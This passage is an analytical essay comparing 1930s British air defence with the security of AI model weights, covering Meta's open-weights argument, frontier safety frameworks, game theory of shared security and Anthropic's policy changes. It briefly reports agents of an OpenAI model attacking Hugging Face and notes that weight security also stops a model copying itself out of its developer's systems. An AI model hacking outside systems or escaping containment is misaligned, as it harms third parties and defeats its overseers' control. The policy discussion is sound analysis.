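On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then the most powerful Conservative in Britain's coalition government, spoke in the House of Commons about air warfare. He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through". The only defence, he said, was to kill more women and children than the enemy did, and faster. He feared that another war would destroy European civilisation, and he hoped that young people would come to insist on abolishing bombing. He was not arguing for a smaller fighter force. Critics later cited the speech as evidence that he thought either rearmament or disarmament futile, depending on which view they wanted to attack.

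Baldwin's claim was a reasonable description of air defence in 1932. The latest bombers could outrun many of the fighters sent to intercept them. Defenders watched and listened for approaching aircraft, which gave them a few minutes' warning, so bombs would be falling before the fighters had climbed high enough to attack. He was wrong to say "always", because that meant no future defence would change the situation.

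The Royal Air Force did put most of its effort into bombers. Its home defence plan of 1923 called for 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons, and the plan of May 1935 called for 68 and 35. The bombers were meant to deter Germany by threatening to bomb it in return. But Britain also increased its spending on the air force, from about £17 million in 1933 to more than £130 million in 1938, and the number of planned fighter squadrons doubled between the two plans. The belief that fighters could not stop bombers seems to have affected what the government bought much more than how much it spent.

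Some officials responded to the same gloomy forecast by looking for a better defence. In 1934 A. P. Rowe, who worked on scientific research at the Air Ministry, read its files on air defence. He warned that Britain would probably lose a war that began within ten years unless scientists found a new way to help the defenders. The ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard. An official also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio expert, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position.

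Hugh Dowding, who ran the air force's research, wanted to see this demonstrated before he paid for it. On 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt and Wilkins parked a van with a radio receiver in a field near the BBC's transmitter at Daventry while a bomber flew back and forth overhead. They detected it up to eight miles away. The government soon released roughly £10,000 for further work, and when war began in September 1939, about 20 radar stations were operating along the coast.

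Detecting a bomber is only useful if a fighter can reach it. In 1936, before the chain of stations existed, the air force began practising interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London. Controllers on the ground received reports of a mock raid's position, worked out where it was heading and directed the fighters by radio. During the same years, manufacturers developed the Hurricane and the Spitfire, which were fast enough to catch the bombers.

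Britain's air force plans shifted toward fighters in 1937 and 1938. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, told the cabinet in December 1937 that Britain did not need to match Germany's bombers. He argued that the air force had to prevent Germany from winning quickly, so that Britain's greater resources could count in a long war. Fighters were also much cheaper than bombers. The air force's leaders objected, but the cabinet sided with Inskip. The planned number of front-line fighters at home rose from 420 in a 1936 plan to 608 in April 1938 and 800 in November 1938.

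Historians disagree about how much the fear of bombers drove policy. Uri Bialer argues that it played a large part in British politics in the 1930s, including the government's attempts to limit or abolish bombing by treaty. John Ferris traces Britain's fighter defence back to the system that protected London in the First World War, and argues that the air force kept improving it in the 1920s and early 1930s. It is also hard to blame Baldwin's speech for the preference for bombers, since the 1923 plan already included two bombers for every fighter. Baldwin was prime minister when the Air Ministry placed its first large orders for Hurricanes and Spitfires in June 1936. Inskip's argument was based as much on cost and the prospect of a long war as on the discovery that fighters could now find bombers.

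So this is weak evidence that believing the odds are hopeless makes people neglect their defences. It is better evidence that a well-founded belief about the odds can go out of date within a few years, and that a forecast of disaster can lead people to prevent it, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Rowe's warning was as gloomy as Baldwin's, but it allowed that disaster could be avoided.

### How the defences did in 1940

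In the summer of 1940 German bombers attacked Britain in daylight, and many of them got through. But radar allowed Dowding, who now led the fighter force, to send up his aircraft when and where they were needed. Between July and October Germany lost nearly 2,000 aircraft and Britain lost more than 1,700. The Germans could not keep losing aircraft at that rate, and they gave up their large daylight raids after a few months.

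A defence does not have to stop most bombers to have this effect, because the attacker needs the same crews and aircraft again the next day, and small losses add up quickly. Between November 1943 and March 1944, Britain lost an average of 5.1 per cent of the bombers it sent on each mission over Germany. At that rate, a crew had roughly a one in five chance of surviving 30 missions. The Americans lost 77 of the 291 bombers they sent against the German ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt on 14 October 1943, and then suspended deep daylight raids without fighter escorts.

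Baldwin was much closer to the truth about night raids. Britain's radar stations faced out to sea, and once a bomber had crossed the coast, a fighter pilot could rarely find it in the dark. Germany lost one of the roughly 450 bombers that attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. The night campaign lasted until May 1941 and killed more than 40,000 civilians. Better radar, on the ground and in the fighters, arrived only in the winter of 1940–41. British night fighters claimed to have shot down three bombers in January 1941 and 96 in May. Germany then moved much of its bomber force east to attack the Soviet Union, so the improved defences were only part of the reason the campaign ended.

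Even a campaign that the defenders could barely resist did less harm than experts had feared. In 1939 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart suggested that bombing could kill or injure 250,000 people in Britain in the first week. The highest estimates of deaths and injuries over all eight months of the main night campaign are about 180,000. Bombing damaged British cities badly, but it did not break morale or cripple industry.

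### What carries over to companies guarding files

The pandemic experiment supports one step in the argument against developers, that people who overestimate a threat may do less about it because they have less faith in the remedy. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a company. Engineers, executives and investors work through a security budget over months, and some of them know far more about computer security than the public knew about viruses in March 2020. A closer test would give security managers the same description of a foreign intelligence service, show a random half of them evidence of a defence that has worked, and compare the budgets the two halves propose.

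British air defence is a riskier comparison, because a bombing campaign must succeed repeatedly, whereas a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Shooting down one bomber in 20 could wear out an air force, but stopping one theft attempt in 20 would be almost worthless. Even if a company stopped 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker who made ten independent ones would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Hackers also risk less than bomber crews, although a spy agency that is caught may lose its agent or have to replace its methods.

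Nuclear weapons gave air defence the same problem, because a single bomber could now destroy a city. Curtis LeMay, who had led the American bombing of Japan, said three months after Hiroshima that no air attack could be completely stopped. Yet defences improved here too. A British estimate from 1964 was that a bomber without countermeasures would meet an average of six missiles, each with a 75 per cent chance of destroying it. If it met exactly six and each worked independently, about one bomber in 4,000 would survive. Several imperfect layers can therefore protect well against an attacker who needs only one success, provided that no single weakness defeats them all. In a computer system, one stolen administrator account might open every layer.

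The British could also tell how well their defence was working, because they knew when a raid had come and could count the wrecked aircraft, even if their early tallies were too high. A developer may not know that anyone has tried to steal its weights, so it has more need of trials like those at Daventry and Biggin Hill, which showed what a defence could do before an enemy attacked. Britain's government was also responsible for the people bombing would harm, while much of the damage from a weight theft may fall on people outside the company.

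Finally, radar is a famous example partly because it worked. In September 1944 Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London. They fell faster than sound, and anyone who said that autumn that Britain could not intercept them was right. Spending more on fighters would not have changed that. More than 1,000 landed in the country and killed over 2,500 people. The attacks ended in March 1945, as Allied armies drove the launch crews out of range.

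## Meta's argument that closed weights would be stolen anyway

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of language models with open weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which argued that closed models would be stolen anyway, so American companies would do better to publish them. The letter is the clearest public example of someone using the ease of theft as a reason not to guard weights. A developer that expects a state to steal its weights can still protect them and hope to be wrong.

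### The passage on China

Zuckerberg was answering people who wanted to keep leading models closed so that China could not have them. He wrote that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", in a passage quoted in South China Morning Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead*. He argued that America's adversaries are "great at espionage", that stealing models that "fit on a thumb drive" is relatively easy, and, in words Time also quoted, that "most tech companies are far from" working in a way that would make such theft harder. He expected that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

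Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. China can steal the weights of leading American models and probably will.
2. Closing the models therefore won't keep them from China.
3. Closing them will keep them from small firms, universities and allies.
4. So closing them does America more harm than good.

Therefore American companies should publish their weights.

He was right that a model could fit on a thumb drive. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and shops already sold one-terabyte thumb drives. Even the several terabytes that Toner estimated for a leading model in 2026 would fit on a portable disk. But the small size only helps a thief who already has access to the machines that hold the weights. A company can limit that access and stop those machines from copying to removable drives.

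### Did China need to steal the models?

Two years later, Chinese companies had come close to the American leaders without any publicly confirmed theft of weights. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding ranking and appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026). The Chinese government called American accusations of distillation "groundless".

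Zuckerberg's forecast that closed models would not hold China back has been fairly accurate, though apparently not for the reason he gave. If Chinese companies catch up through their own research and distillation, guarding weights does less to slow them down.

His forecast about small firms has been less accurate. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish their weights, so a start-up can download a strong model even if every leading American company keeps its own closed. Closed developers also sell access to their models. Customers can't run these models on their own machines or alter them freely, and they may pay more and have less control over their data. These disadvantages are smaller than having no access at all.

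### Theft by one state and release to everyone

Publishing a model immediately gives it to every government, criminal group and individual who can run it, while a theft gives it to one government, possibly months later. That government may want to keep the advantage to itself. It matters how many people have a dangerous model, as well as whether China does.

An open model's trained refusals do little to protect against so many users. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say that removing these safeguards takes little expertise or money, and they point to thousands of modified versions on Hugging Face whose makers have done it deliberately.

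Zuckerberg addressed misuse by small groups elsewhere in the letter, arguing that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. This might work against a criminal gang, but China also has a great deal of computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to entrench their power. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, doubted the argument even for small groups, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a virus can kill long before anyone distributes a treatment.

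### Security that companies could improve

American companies had poor security in 2024, but they could improve it. Zuckerberg implied that a better way existed when he said most companies were far from working in a way that would make theft harder, and he ran one of those companies. Meta expects to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026). The hypothetical $300 million security programme from the earlier example would cost less than 0.25 per cent of that.

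Instead of choosing between open models and badly guarded ones, lawmakers could require developers to improve security. Time called the letter a "deft political move", because bills in California and Washington would have limited what Meta could publish. The Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access. The governor vetoed it that September.

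A comparison of publishing a model with keeping it closed can give the opposite result if it leaves out better security. Suppose a model would do $10 billion of damage in the hands of a hostile state, and another $1 billion in the hands of people who could get it only if the company published it. Publication would be worth $3 billion to small firms, universities and allies. If the company keeps the model closed, the state has a 90 per cent chance of stealing it, which the $300 million security programme would reduce to 60 per cent. The table ignores the developer's own revenue.

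| Policy | Benefit of publication | Expected harm from the state | Harm from others | Cost of programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | $3bn | −$10bn | −$1bn | $0 | −$8bn |
| Close, with present security | $0 | −$9bn | $0 | $0 | −$9bn |
| Close, with the programme | $0 | −$6bn | $0 | −$0.3bn | −$6.3bn |

Publishing the model is better than closing it and guarding it badly, but closing it and guarding it better beats publishing by $1.7 billion. Someone who looked only at the first two rows would miss that option and publish.

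Closing the model comes out ahead on these numbers partly because the model is so dangerous in the state's hands. If the state already had an equally good model, another would help it little, and the $10 billion might fall to nearly nothing. Publishing would then be about $2 billion better than closing the model under present security, without any assumption about theft.

### Meta's best answer to its critics

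Miotti also gave the best-known reply to the passage on China. He told Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free".

Miotti's criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute Meta's argument. If China will get the weights either way, publishing them gives China almost nothing extra and gives everyone else something useful. To refute the argument, Miotti needs to show that closing the model would have kept it from China for long enough to matter, or that the other people who would get it are dangerous.

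Meta could add that it is only one target among several. If five American companies had equally good models, each with an independent 90 per cent risk of theft by China, Meta could cut its own risk to 30 per cent and China would still have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of stealing at least one. Meta's security programme would protect its own weights but make almost no difference to what China has, because China could steal an equally good model from another company.

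This is a better argument than the one in the letter, because it explains why a single company might reasonably think its own efforts futile. But it applies only to models no better than those China could steal elsewhere, and it leaves out people who couldn't steal from any of the five companies but could download a published model. It also supports a rule that binds all five at least as well as it supports publication. If every company cut its risk of theft to 10 per cent, the chance that China would get at least one model would fall to 41 per cent.

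### The case for openness without theft

Most of the letter's case for open models doesn't depend on the claim that closed weights would be stolen. Zuckerberg argued that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let more people find and fix flaws. He also had commercial reasons. Apple's control of the iPhone had long constrained Meta's products, and he didn't want to depend on another company's closed system again. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

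These reasons are all disputable, but none becomes weaker if companies learn to guard weights well. The argument that open models help defenders has since gained some support. When OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the platform had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

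In the letter, Zuckerberg used the theft argument specifically to answer the objection that open models help China. Without it, he would have had to argue that the benefits of openness outweigh the help to China, which is harder to show for a more powerful model.

### What Meta released afterwards

In a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Fortune (2025) contrasted this caution with his enthusiasm a year earlier.

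In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark with closed weights. At first it gave outside access only to selected partners, which made the model more proprietary than those its rivals sold (Fortune, 2026). Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gives no reason for this, though the company hoped to open future versions.

In June, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a reason for the decision. The model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. Wang said Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it runs a model in its own products, but "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model" (quoted in Observer). Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge* reports that the biological findings led directly to the decision. The Reuters story in Business Standard gives a more commercial explanation,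 that the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced Meta to change its strategy.

Wang's reason is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. Meta's controls protect the public only while no one else has the weights, so keeping the weights closed makes sense only if it keeps them from at least some dangerous people. Someone who agrees with the letter could reply that China might steal the model but a lone terrorist would not. That is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that theft by one state is very different from release to everyone.

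On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from the larger and still closed Muse Spark 1.2, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he argues for spreading AI widely so that no company or government gains too much power, and for making American open models the best in the world. He doesn't mention espionage or stolen weights.

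Parts of the essay even undermine the old argument that closed weights would be stolen anyway. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign developers, and he writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, security that delayed a theft by two months would be incredibly valuable too. He comes closest to the old argument when he remarks that competitors copy innovations within months, and he defends distillation as learning from what anyone can observe.

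In October Meta released its most advanced models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Meta sells access to them, as NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* describes, so it now has the commercial interest in closed models that Zuckerberg had attributed to its rivals. Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because users can modify open models. Three Chinese open models scored higher on a test of coding tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*, so the release of Muse Spark Open probably gave China little it didn't already have.

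Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and saw foreign adoption as a good thing. Both remarks come from TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which took at least the first from Bloomberg. By "security" Wang may have meant safety from misuse, but he was still giving a reason to keep the best weights closed, whereas Zuckerberg had used weak security as a reason to open them.

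### Whether the letter was fatalistic

Zuckerberg's argument is partly a sound comparison of policies. A security budget should depend on how much the spending reduces the risk of theft, but a decision to publish can legitimately depend on how high that risk is. Publishing makes it certain that China gets the weights. If China would have a 90 per cent chance of getting them anyway, keeping them closed lowers the chance by only 10 points.

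The argument is fatalistic because it treats the 90 per cent as fixed. He didn't claim that better security would fail, and his remark about how most companies work suggests he thought it would help. But when he wrote that closing models "will not work", he didn't consider what would happen if companies also guarded them properly. For a reader choosing a policy, that omission has the same effect as believing that better security wouldn't make theft less likely.

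A company that publishes its weights also never learns whether it could have kept them from a spy, and its forecast that China would end up with the model comes true immediately. Meta now faces that question with Muse Wonder, because it has chosen to keep the weights, and its safety framework sets targets for protecting them.

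## Safety frameworks that make strong security depend on rivals

By late 2025, twelve developers, including Meta, had published safety frameworks, which METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them, including how well it will guard the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written into theirs that they might accept weaker safeguards if other companies with similar models had weak ones, because the extra protection would then do the world little good.

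Meta could have applied this argument to weights by saying that a thief who can't steal from one company will steal from another. A developer can accept that and still think its own security works.

### Google DeepMind's clause

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (latest version 3.1, 17 April 2026) makes the argument most fully. It calls the safety and security of frontier models a global public good and describes "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied" to models with dangerous abilities. The company says its own use of these mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It makes the same point about its recommended security levels for weights, which it considers "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

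In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described these measures as recommendations for the industry collectively. It added that the company's own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A company blog post the same day, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), called security a "collective-action problem". DeepMind removed the warning about its own adoption from version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that September and has not restored it, though it still holds that it would achieve little by acting alone.

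Other changes in version 3.0 gave rivals' security more weight. DeepMind had already said it might lower the recommended security level for a model no more capable than others on the market. Version 2.0 gave the example of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", but version 3.0 changed the example to publicly available models with weaker security. A rival's weak security alone thus became a reason to lower the level. DeepMind also added a test that can count security below the recommended level as adequate if it at least matches that of other models with similar abilities or risks. If every company used this test, they could all pass with equally weak security.

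Google may still guard its weights well. DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and in version 3.1 it raised the level for models that criminals or terrorists could misuse. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed that increase but criticised the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability. DeepMind does not promise to announce when it has accepted a lower level because of its rivals, so outsiders may not find out.

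### The targets at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind ties each of its targets to RAND's scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds of its own, High and Critical. It bars the company from deploying a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies on his site AI Lab Watch, reported in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High abilities in any of OpenAI's three main risk categories trigger security controls, and that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ones.

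| Company | Trigger | Security target | Attackers covered | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Model adds severe risk of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2 with extra measures ("SL2+") | Insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states | Recommended; DeepMind may accept less if similar models have less |
| Google DeepMind | Company has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Same |
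| Google DeepMind | Model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Same, and DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt it |
| OpenAI | High ability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" standard | None named | Condition of deployment; OpenAI may relax it if a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
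| OpenAI | Critical ability | Left for later | None named | Safeguards required during development too; same exception |

Neither company promises SL5 in these targets. DeepMind attaches its strongest caveat to SL4, the highest level it recommends.

DeepMind also has reasons for its lower targets that are unrelated to rivals. It expects a model that helps people make biological weapons to be most useful to groups with few resources, which probably couldn't steal it. It accepts that states may want the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks, but thinks automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm, so the benefit of stronger security would probably not justify hindering innovation. These claims about who would steal a model and how much damage would follow are disputable, but they aren't fatalistic, because DeepMind doesn't claim that stronger security would fail.

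OpenAI attached more conditions to its clause about rivals. It may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two companies that both followed this rule could not end up at the same low level, since each would have to stay above the other. DeepMind's test of matching or exceeding would allow both to settle at that level. But OpenAI's rule requires good information about a rival's safeguards, and companies keep most details of their security secret.

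### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In 2025, when version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework was current, Stein-Perlman criticized companies for planning only SL3 or SL4 security even for very powerful models. He worried most about models that greatly speed up AI research. If a state can steal such a model as soon as it exists, he argued, the developer can't slow down for safety without the state overtaking it.

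He didn't think companies needed SL5 yet, but he wanted them to prepare so that they could move to it quickly when they did. He thought that compressing the work into less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. In his review of OpenAI's framework, he asked the company for such a plan and for a statement of which attackers it expected to withstand. He based his view of the timing on conversations with security specialists and said he didn't know the details.

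Like Aschenbrenner, Stein-Perlman thinks competition holds security back, since a company that adopted SL5 alone would fall behind. Jeffrey Ladish made a similar argument in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5. Even if a few companies paid for it, he argued, others would not.

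Stein-Perlman suggests that each company state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit publicly when it falls short. The answers would help show whether weak security comes from a coordination problem or from fatalism. A company has a coordination problem if it considers SL5 appropriate but would fall too far behind its rivals by adopting it alone, and it is fatalistic if it settles for SL3 because it believes nothing will stop a determined state.

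Some of his facts are now out of date. DeepMind has raised its lowest target from SL2 to SL2+ and dropped the sentence he quoted about its adoption depending on others. Anthropic, which he treated as a partial exception because it planned to resist state-level theft, has changed that commitment. He also thought OpenAI's Critical thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research sounded very high. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had met the cyberattack threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. His main complaint still applies to DeepMind, whose highest target remains SL4.

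OpenAI's preparations for Astra partly test his claim that security takes years. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its research systems within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It required stronger isolation for code written by models, cut many workloads off from the internet and reduced the standing privileges that let accounts reach sensitive systems. It did this partly by stopping work, including a two-week pause in one kind of training, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new systems. Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the workloads it monitored.

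So a company can add some protection quickly if it accepts the delay. But OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain its own models, and although several would also obstruct a spy, they don't amount to SL5. The episode still counts against the idea that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" without making this conditional on what others did, though after a serious and embarrassing incident.

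### Two companies and one thief

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In their leading example, an airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The worse the other airlines' screening, the less an airline gains from its own. Kunreuther and Heal showed that when the firms are alike, the same costs and risks often allow two stable outcomes, in which either every firm invests in security or none does.

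Ladish describes a similar weakness in the F-35 fighter programme, where Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. Shared suppliers can link competing AI developers in the same way. The developers are also linked because a thief can choose which one to steal from, and DeepMind's clause relies on this second link.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally good models. If a thief steals either model, each company loses $5 billion, because the thief can now compete with both. Stealing the second model as well causes no further loss. As in the earlier example, a $300 million security programme cuts a company's own risk of theft from 90 to 60 per cent. If the two thefts succeed or fail independently, the thief has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one model when neither company buys the programme, 96 per cent when one does and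 84 per cent when both do. The table shows each company's expected cost, including any spending on the programme.

| | B buys the programme | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys the programme** | A: $4.5bn, B: $4.5bn | A: $5.1bn, B: $4.8bn |
| **A does not** | A: $4.8bn, B: $5.1bn | A: $4.95bn, B: $4.95bn |

Buying the programme lowers A's cost from $4.8 billion to $4.5 billion if B also buys it, but raises A's cost from $4.95 billion to $5.1 billion if B doesn't. A should therefore buy it only if B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies are better off if both buy, but if neither has bought, neither gains by buying alone.

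DeepMind's claim about social value holds in this example. The first programme reduces the companies' combined expected loss by $300 million, exactly what it costs. The second reduces it by $1.2 billion.

### When it makes sense to wait

Whether A should buy the programme depends on how likely it thinks B is to buy it. In the example, A should buy if it puts that chance above one in three. If each company puts the chance at one in five, neither buys, and both see their expectations confirmed. This is closer to Merton's bank run than the single-developer case is, because A may correctly believe that security works and still do best to save its money.

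Unlike most depositors, though, A can influence what B does. If A buys the programme first and B can see that it has, B's best response is to buy it too. A's cost is then $4.5 billion instead of $4.95 billion, so waiting for B is a mistake. Kunreuther and Heal were interested in similar cases, in which one firm's investment leads others to invest.

This only works if B can check A's security. As Stein-Perlman points out, even a company that wants to demonstrate how secure it is can't easily do so, so its competitors may reasonably suspect it of skimping on security. An outside auditor whom both companies trusted could help. A definite promise to adopt SL4 by a certain date if named rivals do the same could also help. DeepMind's clause is less useful because the company doesn't say which rivals it means, how it would judge their security or what it would do once they had caught up.

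DeepMind says the security it may need will take time to build, and gives this as a reason for developers to work on it together. If each company waits for its rivals to finish before it starts, none will ever start. A company that expects to need its rivals' cooperation can do the slow preparatory work in the meantime, and wait for them only before adopting the measures that would slow its research.

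With more companies, a modest programme may not be enough. Suppose five companies share the $10 billion loss equally and four have already bought the $300 million programme. If the fifth buys it too, the thief's chance of getting at least one model falls by less than one percentage point, which is worth about $15 million to that company. It would do better not to buy, so companies would tend to drop out of an agreement on this programme. Now suppose a stronger programme cuts each company's risk from 90 to 10 per cent. If the other four have it, the fifth company's purchase lowers the thief's chance from 93 to 41 per cent, which saves that company about $1 billion in expected losses. If the strong programme cost each company less than that, an agreement on it might therefore hold where an agreement on the modest one would not.

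Waiting is reasonable when the rival's behaviour is already settled. If another developer has published the weights of an equally good model, anyone can download it, and A can't keep that level of ability from a thief however much it spends. DeepMind's condition that the entire field must take part is therefore hard to meet. The twelve developers on METR's list don't include Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, the Chinese companies that publish their weights. These companies' models weaken the case for protecting an American model only if they can do the same dangerous things.

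### Whether a rival's model is a good enough substitute

The argument for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that the thief would be just as happy with B's model as with A's. Part of A's $5 billion loss might occur only if the thief took A's own model, perhaps because it is better at something the thief wants. If that part exceeds about $560 million, or 11 per cent of the total, A should buy the programme whatever B does. B's weak security therefore excuses A's only if the two models are very close substitutes.

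For many purposes, the leading models are probably close substitutes. A state that wants a good general assistant or coding tool could use any of several, or download an open one such as Kimi K3. Lohn's estimate that China lags by half a year also suggests that few abilities stay exclusive for long.

A thief is less likely to find a substitute for a model with the abilities that trigger the highest security targets. Someone who wanted Astra's hacking ability would have gained much less from a model below OpenAI's Critical threshold, so only developers with a model at that level would have been alternative targets. The substitute must also be easy for that particular thief to steal. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an agent inside A but only a 20 per cent chance of robbing B. A's programme then lowers the chance that the service gets at least one of the models from 92 to 68 per cent,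 a fall of 24 points. When B is as exposed as A, the fall is three points.

DeepMind notes that the security measures that protect against theft also protect against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Weak security at OpenAI doesn't reduce the value of containing a model at Google, because that model can only escape from Google's systems.

DeepMind's caveat about SL4 is weakest for the first company to build a model that can do its AI researchers' work. Until a rival builds one, whether a thief can get such a model depends on that company's security. If Google were first and a badly guarded rival caught up three months later, Google's SL4 security would have delayed a thief by only three months. Even that delay could matter a great deal if DeepMind is right that someone with enough computing power could use such a model to reach much more powerful abilities "in a short amount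 of time", which is why it recommends SL4 for these models.

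## Anthropic's 2026 change to its state-level security commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise more than Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, implied that the company would protect its most powerful future models against theft by states, and would stop developing them if it couldn't. In February 2026 Anthropic turned that protection into a recommendation for the whole industry, partly because it doubted that a company could provide it alone. Critics thought Anthropic was using a prediction that it would fail as an excuse to drop a duty. But Anthropic has since moved about 150 engineers to security work, and says it delayed a new model to protect its weights.

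### The original promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. These levels cover misuse by customers as well as theft, so they don't correspond exactly to RAND's. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would be like.

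By March 2025 the policy named two model abilities that would require more than ASL-3: giving substantial help to the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources, and dramatically speeding up AI progress. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says people generally understood that once a model had either ability, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, or else pause or slow down. The policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

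Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time those safeguards were needed. So it had doubts from the start, but left the commitment in place for more than two years before changing it in 2026.

### The insider exception of May 2025

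Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model would give little help to novices making chemical or biological weapons. Its planned security measures included giving staff only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed a footnote about which insiders ASL-3 security must stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a state had recruited or coerced. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy, where the company calls the revision minor. ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3.

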